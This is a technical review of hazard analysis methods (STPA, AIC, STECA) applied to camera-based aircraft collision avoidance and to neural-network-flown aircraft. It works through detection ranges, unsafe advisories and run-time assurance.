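where $w$ is the target climb rate, $R$ the detection range, $v$ the closing speed and $t$ the pilot's response time. (The formula holds if the aircraft reaches $w$ before the two meet.) For this advisory, Julian and Kochenderfer assume an acceleration of between 8.33 and 16.2 ft per second squared. Those values cut the 83 ft to between 46 and 64 ft.

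The first calculation also measures separation at the moment the aircraft meet. A near mid-air collision begins earlier, as soon as they are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. At this closing speed, they reach the 500 ft limit 1.3 seconds before they meet. At that point, the ownship has climbed only 52 ft if it reaches its climb rate instantly, or 18 to 32 ft if it takes a realistic time to do so.

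A stronger advisory would still not produce enough vertical separation. VerticalCAS cannot start with its strong climb, because the previous advisory restricts the next one. According to *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), a strong climb or descent straight after "clear of conflict" could confuse pilots. Even if the logic strengthened its advisory while the pilot was still reacting, and the pilot went straight to a 2,500 ft per minute climb at the five-second mark, the ownship would gain only 59 to 85 ft by the time the aircraft met. Many light aircraft could not climb that fast, and one that manages 750 ft per minute would gain at most 42 ft.

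Response time matters much more. An autopilot that responds in one second gains 146 to 164 ft by the time the aircraft meet, and at least 114 ft by the time they are within 500 ft horizontally. The detector, with its range unchanged, is therefore adequate with the autopilot but not with the pilot.

VerticalCAS calculates its advisories for a response close to the autopilot's. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), which uses networks based on VerticalCAS, the ownship follows its previous advisory during each one-second step, so its response is delayed by one second, as in Julian and Kochenderfer's equations. The 2021 paper acknowledges that a human pilot may not respond instantly and could be accelerating in the opposite direction. With the slower pilot in the loop, the logic's process model is therefore wrong about the pilot and potentially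 about the intruder too. The logic calls for a climb that would give enough separation after a one-second delay, but the pilot achieves less than half of that climb.

Rearranging the formula gives the detection range the system needs. From level flight, the pilot needs five seconds to respond, four seconds to climb 100 ft at full rate, and another 1.5 seconds to make up for the slow start at the lower acceleration. This gives a testable constraint that the logic must issue its first advisory at least 10.5 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. At a closing speed of 120 m per second, the detector must find the intruder when it is at least 1,412 m away, which includes the 152 m (500 ft) of horizontal separation. At 140 m per second, the fastest closure in the AVOIDDS encounters, the required range is 1,622 m.

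The training images contain few aircraft that far away. Smyers and colleagues drew the distances from a distribution specified for each type of aircraft. According to those distributions, only about 7 per cent of the images show an aircraft beyond 1,000 m, and about 0.7 per cent, or roughly 475 of the 72,000, show one beyond 1,600 m. The average distance for the two smaller types is 400 m, which at 120 m per second is 3.3 seconds from a collision. Smyers and colleagues found that their detector got worse with distance, although a detector can work at distances that are rare in its training images. Anyone who wants to pair it with a human pilot should test it separately beyond 1,400 m.

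The calculation is still simplified. It assumes that the system acts on its first detection, whereas a tracker that waits one second for confirmation uses up another 120 m. It also assumes that the intruder flies straight and level, and that both aircraft are at the same altitude. Equal altitude is the hardest case if the ownship climbs away from the intruder, because an intruder that would have passed 50 ft below leaves only 50 ft to gain.

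### A climb into the intruder

A detector can find an intruder in good time and still cause the logic to give a climb advisory towards it. Suppose the intruder is 1,000 m away and on course to pass 60 ft above the ownship. At that distance, 60 ft is about one degree above the horizontal. The software calculates relative altitude by taking the vertical position of the box in the image, correcting for the aircraft's pitch, and multiplying the resulting angle by the range.

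An error in range changes only the size of the estimated altitude difference, but an error in angle can make an intruder above the ownship appear to be below it. For example, the detector might draw a box around both the intruder and a dark patch of cloud beneath it, which puts the centre of the box too low. If the resulting angle error is slightly more than one degree, the process model places the intruder below the ownship, the logic gives a climb advisory, and the pilot follows it. The ownship then climbs the same 46 to 64 ft that was too little to avoid a collision earlier, which is about enough to hit an intruder 60 ft above it.

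A bounding box that is wrong for one second may do no harm, since VerticalCAS can reverse its advisory before the pilot responds. The dangerous errors last for several seconds. A cloud that stays behind the intruder could cause one. A pitch reading that is off by a degree could also cause one, even if every bounding box is correct, so an analyst who checked only the detector's accuracy would miss it.

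Inverting the unsafe control action gives the constraint that the logic must not issue a climb advisory when the intruder is above and the climb would reduce the vertical separation. The scenario shows that, to comply, the logic needs an estimate of relative altitude with a margin of error that accounts for error in both the bounding box and the pitch reading. The logic must then choose a direction based on the full range within that margin, not only the best estimate.

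That requirement can conflict with the constraint on late advisories. When the margin includes altitudes both above and below the ownship, the safest choice may be to wait for better images. At 1,000 m, there is no time to wait if the pilot takes five seconds to respond. The designers would need a longer detection range or another avoidance maneuver, such as a turn. VerticalCAS has no turn advisories, but the versions of ACAS X for drones do.

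If the intruder's location comes from an interrogation, the AVOIDDS simulator cannot reproduce this scenario, no matter how many encounters it runs. Smyers and colleagues suggest that future work account for uncertainty about the intruder's state.

The same unsafe control action can occur even when the estimate is perfect. Julian and Kochenderfer trained neural networks to replace the 1.22-gigabyte VerticalCAS table. The networks take up 103 kilobytes and choose the same advisory as the table 94.9 per cent of the time. Most of the differences may be harmless, but an analyst of a system that uses the networks would have to check whether any of them results in a climb towards an intruder.

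Julian and Kochenderfer address this by computing every situation the aircraft could reach under the networks' advisories. They prove that none of these is a near mid-air collision, provided that both aircraft stay within set limits on how they accelerate or turn. The method can include sensor errors up to a chosen size. It would therefore cover a box one degree too low, but not an intruder that the detector misses altogether, because a miss is not an error of limited size.

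### A false "clear of conflict"

In the other scenario, the detector finds an intruder early enough. The intruder is at the ownship's altitude and 1,600 m away, which leaves 13.3 seconds before the two aircraft meet. The logic gives a climb advisory, and the pilot begins to climb five seconds later. Even at the lower acceleration, the ownship will be about 171 ft above the intruder when they meet.

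As the ownship climbs, the intruder drops below the horizon, and its background changes from sky to fields or hills, where aircraft are harder to detect. Climbing at 7.6 m per second while flying at 60 m per second also raises the nose by about seven degrees, which moves the intruder down the image by the same angle. Two seconds into the climb, the detector starts to miss the intruder. The tracker drops the track, and VerticalCAS, which no longer receives an intruder track, outputs "clear of conflict".

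If the pilot levels off immediately at the highest acceleration that VerticalCAS allows for, the ownship ends up about 30 ft above its original altitude. If the pilot reacts a second later, it ends up about 67 ft above. Both are inside the 100 ft limit, and a pilot who returns to the original altitude loses even that separation. The detector may find the intruder again at 500 m, but only 4.2 seconds then remain, less than the pilot's response time. The logic also has to start again with a weaker advisory, because its previous one was "clear of conflict".

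No component has failed in this sequence. The detector has missed an aircraft, as it normally does for about one in eleven, and the tracker, the logic and the pilot have all acted as intended. The advisory made the intruder harder to detect. A descent would have put the intruder against the sky, where the tracker would more likely have kept its track, but VerticalCAS has no variable for the background, so it cannot account for it.

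The unsafe control action gives the constraint that the logic must not output "clear of conflict" during an avoidance manoeuvre while the intruder is still on a collision course. The logic cannot currently comply, because it cannot distinguish an intruder that has gone from one that the detector has lost. The scenario suggests the more specific constraint that, when a track disappears during an advisory, the logic must treat the intruder's state as unknown and keep the advisory until the intruder would have passed or a new track shows that it is no longer a threat.

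Leveson recommends an "unknown" value for every variable in a process model, both at startup and after the loss of an important sensor. For example, if a pilot restarts TCAS in flight and its altitude defaults to zero, it gives no advisories until it reads its own altimeter, because its process model places the aircraft on the ground. The pilot may think TCAS is fully working.

To keep the advisory for the right length of time, the logic needs an estimate of when the intruder would have passed. A camera can estimate this time better than its poor range estimates suggest. If the software underestimates every range by half, it also underestimates the closing speed by half, and the error cancels when it divides range by closing speed. Random errors from one frame to the next do not cancel, so the estimate would have to come from a long enough stretch of track before the dropout.

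### Is a missed detection an unsafe control action?

The table of unsafe control actions has no entry for the detector because the illustration treats the detector as a sensor. A missed intruder is therefore faulty feedback, which explains why the avoidance logic gives no advisory or gives one too late. An analyst could instead treat the detector as a controller whose command is to declare an intruder. Failing to declare an intruder on a collision course would then be an unsafe control action.

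Leveson and Thomas distinguish controllers from sensors by purpose and authority. A controller makes decisions to achieve a goal and has authority over what it controls. A sensor can trigger a response without being a controller. For example, a high temperature reading can cause a controller to turn on a fan, but the reading is not a command. By this test the detector is a sensor, since it has no authority over the avoidance logic and no responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. The argument for calling it a controller is that detection rules determine whether the avoidance logic has anything to act on. A bounding box appears only if its score passes a threshold, and some systems declare an intruder only after several consistent detections.

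Treating the detector as a sensor keeps the analysis focused on the whole control loop. A missed frame matters only through what the tracker and the avoidance logic do next, and the resulting constraint applies to the logic, where engineers can write a rule and test it. This approach produced the requirement to keep an advisory after losing the track. Its drawback is that the detector is only a label on an arrow during the third step, which is the most systematic part of STPA. In the fourth step, the analyst gets a general list of sensor problems from Leveson and Thomas, such as power loss, delay, wear and unexpected conditions around the sensor. A detector that misses gliders because its training images contained none doesn't fit this list well. The closest item is a sensor not designed to provide the necessary feedback.

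Treating the detector as a controller reveals its errors early, because the analyst has to consider all four ways a declaration could be unsafe. The resulting constraint, "The detector must declare every intruder on a collision course", is much less useful, because no detector meets it and nobody can check it against every possible image. It also encourages engineers to improve the detector when changing the avoidance logic might help more. The fourth step is awkward too, because the analyst has to look for flaws in the controller's algorithm and process model, and a learned detector has no separate process model to inspect.

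Leveson and Thomas say that confusing a command with feedback usually has little effect on the results, because an analyst who overlooks a missing command in the third step will find the same problem as missing feedback in the fourth. That is true if the analyst completes the fourth step carefully. But the fourth step offers less guidance than the third, so the choice between command and feedback probably matters more for a learned detector than they suggest.

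In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analyse a proposed flight test of an aircraft controlled by a neural network. They avoid the choice by defining unsafe control actions as "control actions or feedback" that are unsafe in one of the four ways. This definition is broad enough to include a missed detection, but they list "fails to detect other aircraft on collision course" as one of 14 common cause scenarios, which are conditions identified before the main analysis that could lead to a hazard. Hobbs and colleagues say it was sometimes hard to decide whether such items were hazards or scenarios. They decided by asking whether the item could cause a hazard already on their list.

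A reasonable compromise is to model the detector as a sensor but to put STPA's four questions to its feedback as well. For the camera-based loop, this gives:

| How the report of an intruder could be unsafe | Detector or tracking error | What the avoidance logic may do |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The detector misses the intruder throughout | Give no advisory |
| Given | The detector puts a box on a cloud or treetop | Give an advisory towards terrain or other traffic |
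| Given with the wrong position | The box is too low in the image | Give a climb advisory towards an intruder above |
| Too late | The first detection comes at short range | Give an advisory that leaves too little time |
| Stopped too soon | The detector loses the intruder during the manoeuvre | Give "clear of conflict" too early |
| Continued too long | The tracker keeps predicting an intruder that has turned away | Keep the ownship climbing or descending for no reason |

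The last row describes a side effect of the fix for a lost track. Keeping an advisory after the detector loses the intruder protects the ownship if the intruder is still approaching, but if it has turned away, the ownship keeps climbing or descending unnecessarily, possibly towards terrain or another aircraft. The designers therefore need to limit how long the logic may keep an advisory without a new detection, and they cannot get that limit from STPA.

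## Inferring unsafe actions from an incomplete description

The worked analysis relied on a published avoidance logic and a public simulator. Early in a project, an analyst may have only a few sentences about what the system is for. Analysts cannot use STPA to examine a command that nobody has described, so they first have to infer what the system does and how it could do it unsafely. In *An AIC-based approach for articulating unpredictable problems in open complex environments*, Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024) of the University of Southampton tried this on a camera-based collision avoidance system. They took the problem from AVOIDDS and reasoned from a short brief, without running a detector or a simulation.

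### A theory of organisations, applied to aircraft

The study builds on Appreciation, Influence, Control (AIC) rather than using STPA. AIC is a theory of organisations that Smith developed through work for bodies such as the World Bank. Smith wrote for leaders about how purpose and power relate in an organisation. The Southampton researchers adapted the theory for engineers. They treat every system as if it had one primary purpose and sort its interactions with other systems into three kinds.

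*AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) illustrates control, influence and appreciation with a drone. The drone's guidance software controls the flight controller because it sets the controller's priorities directly. The software influences the propulsion because it can act on it only through the flight controller, so the result is less certain. The flight controller can neither change nor avoid the wind, so it has to appreciate the wind, which means allowing for it.

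Like STPA, the study's AIC method starts from an unsafe interaction between systems, not from a broken part, and works back to the actions that contributed to it. In STPA, the analyst then asks the same four questions about every command, whereas in AIC the analyst has to infer the unsafe action without a list of types to check. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *AIC approach for intelligent systems requirements elicitation*, had already added such a list by combining AIC with HAZOP, a technique from the chemical industry in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each part of a process. They left a comparison with STPA to future work.

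The format comes from chain-of-thought prompting, a way of getting a language model to solve a problem in explicit steps, but here a person does the reasoning. At each step, the system's architect receives a question and a guiding prompt, and answers with a sentence that begins "The architect asserts that". Architects may revise earlier answers, and they decide when each step is complete.

### The eight steps

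| Step | What the architect works out | Answer for the collision avoidance system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The unsafe behaviour | Two or more aircraft come into unplanned contact in flight. One has a camera-based avoidance system, and the intruder's path crosses another aircraft's |
| 2 | The systems that contribute to it | The avoidance system, the intruder and the ownship |
| 3 | The unsafe action of each system | The avoidance system's perception model fails to detect the intruder |
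| 4 | Each system's primary purpose | To detect intruders reliably and correctly (later revised) |
| 5 | What the system must influence | The pilot's decisions, by adding to the pilot's awareness of the surrounding airspace |
| 6 | What it must control | A predictive model that forecasts the intruder's position and the risk of collision |
| 7 | What it must appreciate | The limits of the camera images, including the sun's position relative to the camera |
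| 8 | The factors involved, and how often the analysis mentions each | 104 factors, with the pilot's decision-making mentioned most, 11 times |

Revisiting earlier answers did some good. While identifying the systems involved, the researchers considered how the intruder's motion would affect the camera system, then returned to the first step to add that the intruder is always moving.

### From "most likely" to "only"

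The third step determines the focus of the rest of the analysis. The answer to the first step describes a collision in which one aircraft had an avoidance system, but not what that system was doing. Al-Shareefy and colleagues infer that the system's perception model failed to detect the intruder, and they call this the most likely contribution to the collision. In the next sentence, they formally assert that it is the system's "only potential unsafe action". They give no argument for the change from "most likely" to "only".

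A missed intruder is a sensible first guess, since a system that detects nothing gives no warning. But even "most likely" needs evidence that the study did not have. If $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are all the ways an encounter could go wrong, and a complete miss is one of them, then

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{collision}) = \frac{P(\text{collision} \mid \text{miss})\,P(\text{miss})}{\sum_i P(\text{collision} \mid e_i)\,P(e_i)}$$

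In a hypothetical set of 1,000 encounters that would end in a collision without an advisory, the detector misses the intruder throughout in 10 and finds it late in 50. All 10 misses and half of the late detections end in a collision. A miss is therefore twice as likely as a late detection to end in a collision, but misses account for only 10 of the 35 collisions. A desk analyst who doesn't know how often each error occurs or how often it leads to a collision cannot tell which causes more collisions.

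The word "only" is correct only if every other term in that sum is zero. But in the worked analysis, a wrong position, a late first detection and a lost track could each lead to a collision, and ViSafe's false detections disrupted its avoidance logic. Read broadly, "failure to detect" can include the late detection and the lost track, since the detector misses the intruder in some of the images. A wrong position and a false alarm still fall outside it, because the detector reports an aircraft in both cases.

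The study's own results also contradict the assertion. The researchers say their approach uncovered problems that include an attacker who changes the detection threshold or delays the warning. A delayed warning is an unsafe action, and a lower threshold would produce false alarms. They also list birds as a factor, and one likely problem is that the detector will report them as aircraft. The paper describes revisions to the first and fourth steps but none to the third.

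Much of the information missing from the brief was available elsewhere. Smyers and colleagues describe the whole loop from image to advisory, and they count how often the system issues an alert because they want it to prevent collisions with as few alerts as possible. Anyone working from that description would have had reason to put needless advisories on the list. An analyst can fill this kind of gap by reading more or asking the designers, but has to run tests to learn how the detector responds to a type of aircraft it has never seen, because no document contains the answer.

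### A purpose that changed

In the fourth step, the architect imagines that the system wants to master whatever skill would prevent the unsafe action. If a system's only fault is failing to detect intruders, the architect makes detecting them its purpose. This purpose stays the same in every situation because later steps derive everything else from it. The researchers asserted that no other primary purpose was possible.

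They replaced this purpose one step later. In the fifth step, they had to identify what the system must influence beyond its direct control, and they began to doubt that detection was a practical purpose. They decided that it was "too thought-restraining" and redefined the purpose as helping the ownship's pilot to appreciate how safe the surrounding airspace is, with detection as a means to that end. This revision is the most useful part of the study because they found, by answering a later question, that an earlier answer was too narrow.

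Al-Shareefy and colleagues applied the new purpose to the remaining steps, but they should also have returned to the third step and used it to revisit the list of unsafe actions. If the system exists to help the pilot, then anything that misleads the pilot is potentially unsafe, including a false alarm, a climb advisory towards the intruder, or an all-clear while the threat remains.

The redefined purpose is still a guess, because Smyers and colleagues do not describe a pilot, and the contributing systems listed in the second step do not include one unless "ownship" covers the crew. For a drone whose autopilot carries out the advisories, "helping the pilot" would be the wrong purpose, and most of the factors about the pilot would not apply.

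The same researchers' later method for finding unforeseen scenarios would have caught some of the omissions. It takes an interaction the architect has already described and changes its kind, its direction, its effect, or all three. Several of Al-Shareefy and colleagues' examples concern collision avoidance. When they change the effect on the pilot from supportive to obstructive, the system restricts the pilot's manoeuvres too much in dense traffic near an airport. When they change it to neutral, the system enters a diagnostic mode in flight and stops giving warnings. When they change the kind of interaction from influence to control, the pilot, under stress, follows the system's directions completely. These unsafe behaviours differ from a missed intruder, and two of them correspond roughly to STPA's "given" and "not given". None of the changes concerns timing as such, so an architect could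 apply all of them and still not think of a late advisory.

### What counting mentions measures

In the eighth step, the architect counts how often each factor appears in the analysis. Al-Shareefy and colleagues treat the most frequently mentioned factors as the most influential, so they call the pilot's decision-making the most critical factor in the problem.

The count reflects how the researchers wrote their analysis. Pilot decisions became prominent when the researchers changed the system's purpose. The method then repeats such terms by design, because in the sixth step the architect takes each influence action from the fifth and treats it as the purpose of a control action. If the researchers had kept detection as the purpose, a factor such as the camera or the intruder's position might well have come first. The count also depends on how factors are named. The researchers counted the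 pilot's decision-making and awareness as two factors, and an analyst who merged them would get a higher total for the pilot without learning anything new about aircraft.

The ranking also doesn't help much with deciding what to leave out. The researchers warn that rarely mentioned factors may be "red flags" for surprises, so high and low counts are both reasons to pay attention. Pilot decisions may be critical in a system that advises a pilot, as the five-second response time in the worked analysis suggests, but eleven mentions are not evidence that they are.

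No independent team has repeated the study, so it is unknown whether other architects with the same brief would find about 104 factors, or largely the same ones. One reason to doubt it is that each step ends when the architect is satisfied. STPA leaves less to individual judgement in its early steps, but Harkleroad and colleagues were unsure that even trained analysts using it would write the same requirements.

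### Which of the factors are new

The researchers' one external check on their method is a list of factors they say it added to those in AVOIDDS. Comparing the list with the dataset's published parameters shows how many of the factors are actually new.

| Factor the study claims to add | Does AVOIDDS already vary it? |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | Yes |
| Ownship pitch, roll and yaw | Yes |
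| Intruder pitch, roll and yaw | Heading (yaw) only |
| Sun's position relative to the camera | Indirectly, through the time of day and the ownship's heading and pitch |
| Drones, birds and military aircraft | No |
| Fog, humidity and raindrops | No |
| Cloud turbulence | No, although it has six cloud conditions |

Of the eleven factors, AVOIDDS fully covers two and partly covers another two. The error about distance is odd, because distance is one of the dataset's main variables and Smyers and colleagues report their detector's performance at different ranges. They name five kinds of variation: aircraft type, weather, region, time of day and relative geometry. The error probably arose because Al-Shareefy and colleagues' summary of the dataset omits relative geometry, which includes distance and heading.

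The images contain many different sun angles relative to the camera, because the sun's direction follows from the date, time and place, and the ownship's heading and pitch determine where the camera points. But every image is set on 1 January, when the sun never rises more than about 30 degrees above the horizon at the latitudes of the four airports. In June it reaches about 76 degrees at Palo Alto, so the dataset includes no high summer sun. An analyst who considered the sun as a separate factor could have found this gap, although the study does not mention it.

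The other seven add something new, and several belong in any test plan. Rain on the lens, fog and birds are ordinary conditions for a camera on an aircraft. In STPA, though, they are possible causes of unsafe actions and belong in the fourth step. A longer list of causes does not make up for missing unsafe actions. Birds matter far more to an analyst who has listed false alarms than to one who is looking only for missed aircraft.

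A desk analysis can identify a factor that might affect detection, but not the size or even the direction of its effect. Smyers and colleagues expected clear weather to be easy, but their detector did worse in it than under most kinds of cloud. They suggest that terrain camouflages the intruder better in clear air, or that cloud provides a paler background with more contrast. Both explanations are plausible in hindsight, but an architect working from a brief would probably have ranked clear weather last among the conditions to worry about.

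### Working from a concept of operations

The sponsors of a new aviation system usually write a concept of operations before designing it. This document describes in ordinary language who will use the system, what each party will do and how they will work together. Fleming (2015), in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, introduced Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for analysing such documents that is based on the same theory of accidents as STPA. Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, say that STPA is more useful later, when more of the design exists, but Harkleroad and colleagues recommended STPA itself for early development.

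For each passage of the document, the analyst identifies who or what is acting, classifies it as a controller, an actuator, a controlled process or a sensor, describes what it does in that role, and gives a reason for the classification. Fleming and Leveson demonstrate this on a US plan in which aircraft follow agreed paths through space and time. In one passage, the aircraft and the ground both monitor whether the aircraft is keeping to its path. Because the text places this monitoring in two locations, the analyst records it as two sensors. The resulting loops gradually join into a control structure.

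The analyst then makes three checks for hazardous scenarios. The first is whether someone is responsible for each safety constraint and no other goal conflicts with it. The second is whether each control loop is complete, meaning its controller has a suitable goal, some way to act and the feedback it needs. The third is whether controllers that share a process coordinate with each other.

The US plan made air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart and for keeping them on their agreed paths. If an agreed path leads towards another aircraft, a controller who brings an aircraft back onto it creates the hazard by carrying out the second responsibility. Fleming and Leveson derived the constraint that separation takes precedence in every procedure, algorithm and display. They also found that an aircraft could receive approved paths from both air traffic control and its airline's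 operations centre. One remedy is to forbid the two from negotiating with the aircraft at the same time.

Neither finding depends on how any software works, and a reader can trace both to particular statements in the plan. This is an advantage over the Southampton inference, which is not based on a particular passage. A conventional preliminary hazard analysis of the same plan listed causes such as "human error" and proposed extensive testing to remedy software errors. STECA's results are much more specific, but its inventors chose the examples, so the comparison cannot show how much each method misses.

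### STECA on uncrewed aircraft

*Deriving safety constraints for integration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Urano, 2016), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, is the closest application to camera-based avoidance. It analyses two scenarios from the FAA's 2012 concept for uncrewed aircraft, in which an uncrewed Boeing 747 taxis at an airport and crosses an ocean. A pilot on the ground commands the aircraft, while another crew member watches a "sense and avoid" system that detects other traffic and recommends manoeuvres. The concept lists airborne sensors, position broadcasts from other aircraft and ground radar as inputs that this system may combine, but it does not set detailed requirements. Urano therefore knew about as little of the detection method as Al-Shareefy and colleagues did.

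The concept did describe the people involved, which led to a wider range of results. In one scenario, the pilot takes avoiding action too late, or not at all, because they believe there is no danger. Possible causes include late detection at night or in bad weather, a position error that the display does not show, and a crew member who is resting or slow to pass on a warning. In another, the crew member says nothing because they assume the pilot is not about to manoeuvre, and the pilot takes the silence to mean that the way is clear. In a third, the pilot hesitates because an instruction from air traffic control contradicts the crew member's warning, much like the conflict at Überlingen that the worked analysis had to leave out.

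Some of the resulting constraints would be directly useful to a designer. Urano requires any assessment of detection delay to include the time the crew member and pilot need to communicate. At the closing speed of 120 m per second used in the worked analysis, three seconds of conversation would use up 360 m of detection range. Urano also requires that the system alert the crew when a position is very uncertain, that someone specify which instruction prevails, and that the aircraft have a planned path to follow if sense and avoid fails. But another constraint requires the system to detect aircraft in any weather, by day or night, which no camera can do.

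Urano acknowledges that STECA cannot find hazardous scenarios that the concept describes poorly, and calls the analysis incomplete for lack of resources and information. But the method makes such gaps visible. Urano describes each controller in a table with 15 entries. For the operations centre's part in a change of altitude, Urano left 12 of them blank, because the concept describes little more than the pilot conferring with the centre. Urano then derived a constraint that someone must define the centre's responsibilities. This is a better response to missing information than the Southampton study's, because the question stays open until someone who knows the answer supplies it.

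The thesis has no scenario in which the sense-and-avoid system reports an aircraft that isn't there. Urano criticises a 2009 hazard assessment by EUROCONTROL and the company Ebeni for finding fewer hazards and less specific causes. But one of that assessment's six hazards is an uncrewed aircraft that departs from air traffic control's instructions so often that it overloads the controller. A detector with frequent false alarms could cause this. Unlike the STECA analysis, the older assessment therefore contains an entry that would lead an analyst to false alarms.

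### Listing every type before judging likelihood

STPA's four categories require the analyst to consider each way an output could be unsafe, whereas STECA's questions about responsibilities, loops and coordination do not. The categories work even with a very short brief. An analyst who knows only that the aircraft has a camera-based collision avoidance system can't tell whether it displays traffic to a pilot, issues advisories or steers the aircraft itself. The analyst can still write down all four types of unsafe output, as in the earlier table of unsafe control actions, and fill in the consequences once the design is known. For example, a false detection might only distract a pilot looking at a display, but it would turn an aircraft that steers itself.

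It makes sense to ask which action is most likely only after listing the possible unsafe actions. This order matters because leaving out a dangerous action affects everything derived from the list, while including one that turns out to be harmless only takes the analyst a few extra hours. In the Southampton study, the single unsafe action determined the system's original purpose, and no later step required the researchers to return to the actions they had left out.

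Listing the types of unsafe action supports only the claim that the analyst has not overlooked a type for the listed commands. It does not show how often unsafe actions occur, and it cannot reveal a command that the description omits. For example, TCAS exchanges messages with the other aircraft's TCAS so that the two aircraft do not both climb. If a brief for a new system left out a similar exchange, asking the four questions about its advisories would not reveal the omission. STECA might reveal it if the concept of operations mentioned two aircraft manoeuvring at once, because the analyst would look for coordination between them.

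The two approaches therefore work well together. A concept of operations supplies the controllers, their responsibilities and some of their commands, and the four categories keep the analyst from considering only the most obvious fault. *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* (Poh, 2025), another MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, starts with STPA at this early stage. Its case study is air traffic management for urban air mobility (short flights by small aircraft over cities), and the first function it develops is collision avoidance.

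Some guesses will remain. Designers who lack information make assumptions and base decisions on them, and the design can become unsafe if an assumption turns out to be false or stops being true. Poh's thesis includes a procedure for identifying such assumptions and making sure they stay valid during development and in service. Al-Shareefy and colleagues already begin their sentences with "The architect asserts that", and could easily add how to check each assertion. The designers could confirm in a single conversation that the system advises a pilot. Checking that a missed intruder is the only unsafe action would require test flights or simulations that record false alarms, position errors and lost tracks as well as misses. The developers would need to recheck an assumption that false alarms are rare whenever they retrained the detector or changed its threshold.

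## Reported analyses of aircraft flown by neural networks

When a neural network flies an aircraft, even its designers cannot list everything it might do. Several teams have applied STPA to such aircraft. In most of these analyses, including *RL-STPA* (2026), which used a simulated drone, the network steers but does not have to find other aircraft in images. Some of the results still apply to a learned detector, but others rely on a safeguard that a camera-only system lacks.

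### A wingman with three safeguards

Hobbs and colleagues analysed "Have Leash", a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a lead aircraft piloted by a human. They did the analysis before anyone had built the system, to find its requirements. The network would learn by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good results (reinforcement learning). It would fly either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight-control software.

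Three safeguards protect the wingman from the network's mistakes. Run-time assurance is a program that checks each command from the network and changes any that would break a safety rule. Here it enforces a minimum distance from the lead aircraft and a geofence, a boundary around the test area. An envelope monitor gives control to an onboard safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits on quantities such as speed, roll or load. The X-62's existing monitor covers more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

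The upper level of the control structure contains the ground station, the lead, the wingman and other aircraft. The lower level is inside the wingman. There, the network sends its desired pitch, roll, speed and yaw to the run-time assurance, which sends a corrected version to a selector. The selector passes either that version or the safety pilot's commands to the airframe, depending on the envelope monitor. Position reports for the lead and the wingman go back to the network, the run-time assurance, the envelope monitor and the pilot.

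Hobbs and colleagues put STPA's four questions to the feedback in this diagram as well as to the commands. Some of their results are:

| Source | Unsafe command or feedback | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Gives a command that would break safe separation | Training ignored the safety constraints | Penalise violations during training, use run-time assurance during training, or both |
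| Run-time assurance | Gives a command that breaks safe separation | A position report is faulty | Check inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if one is unreasonable |
| Run-time assurance | Gives a correction too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the time slot |
| Run-time assurance | Gives no correction when one is necessary | Someone switches it back on when the wingman is already too close | Warn the crew before they switch it on |
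| Airframe | Gives a wrong estimate of the aircraft's state | A sensor is in error | The safety pilot checks the instruments and looks outside |
| Lead aircraft | Does not report its position when the wingman is near | The data link drops out | Alert the people in charge and follow a contingency plan |

The analysis also changed the design. It identified a need for six more signals, including one that shows the crew which source the selector is using. The crew can enter a new geofence in flight, and if the new boundary is too close, no command can keep the aircraft inside it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore decided that the crew's interface should check a new boundary before passing it on.

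Other requirements are vague. Several call for a "reasonable" tolerance or an "appropriate contingency plan", and the researchers admit that working out the plans is a substantial task. They describe the detailed tables as unfinished and leave the designers to set acceptable rates for missed and unnecessary corrections.

### One position report for the network and its safeguard

The run-time assurance replaces the network's desired command $u_{\text{des}}$ with the closest command that satisfies every safety constraint:

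$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_i(x,u) + \alpha(h_i(x)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $x$ is the state of the two aircraft, and $h_i$ is a safety margin that is positive when the aircraft is safe. The function $\alpha$ grows with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. The constraint therefore limits how fast the margin can shrink, more strictly as the margin gets smaller, and keeps it from falling below zero.

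In a simplified, hypothetical case, the wingman can change speed instantly and must stay 500 ft behind the lead. The margin is the distance minus 500 ft, and $\alpha$ is a tenth of the margin per second. The run-time assurance limits the closing speed to 100 ft per second at 1,500 ft, 10 ft per second at 600 ft, and zero at 500 ft, whatever the network commands.

Suppose the position data shows twice the true distance. When the aircraft are 600 ft apart, the calculation uses 1,200 ft and allows a closing speed of 70 ft per second. It reduces the closing speed to zero only when they are 250 ft apart. If the data omits the lead aircraft, there is no constraint for it, and the network's command passes through unchanged.

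Run-time assurance does its calculation independently of the network, but the control structure shows that both use the same position reports. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless describe it as completely independent of the network. A check against past values would detect a lead aircraft that appears to jump half a mile in a second. It would not detect an error present from the start, or an aircraft that never appeared in the data and so has no past values.

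The safety pilot's view from the cockpit is the only separate source of information about the lead, and the network can fly the wingman to a position where the pilot loses sight of the lead. Within 500 ft, the wingman should stay at or below the lead's altitude so that the pilot can see the lead. The network learns this "soft" constraint through rewards, but the run-time assurance does not enforce it. The pilot therefore has to intervene if the lead stays out of sight long enough for a collision to become possible.

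If a learned detector replaced the position report, its errors would reach both the network and the safeguard. ViSafe has the same weakness, since the proof for its avoidance logic assumes accurate perception, and a drone has no pilot on board to look outside. Testing would also be harder. Have Leash could begin with a computer-generated lead aircraft whose position reports go to the real wingman. A camera on the wingman would record only empty sky, so the testers would have to add the lead aircraft to its images.

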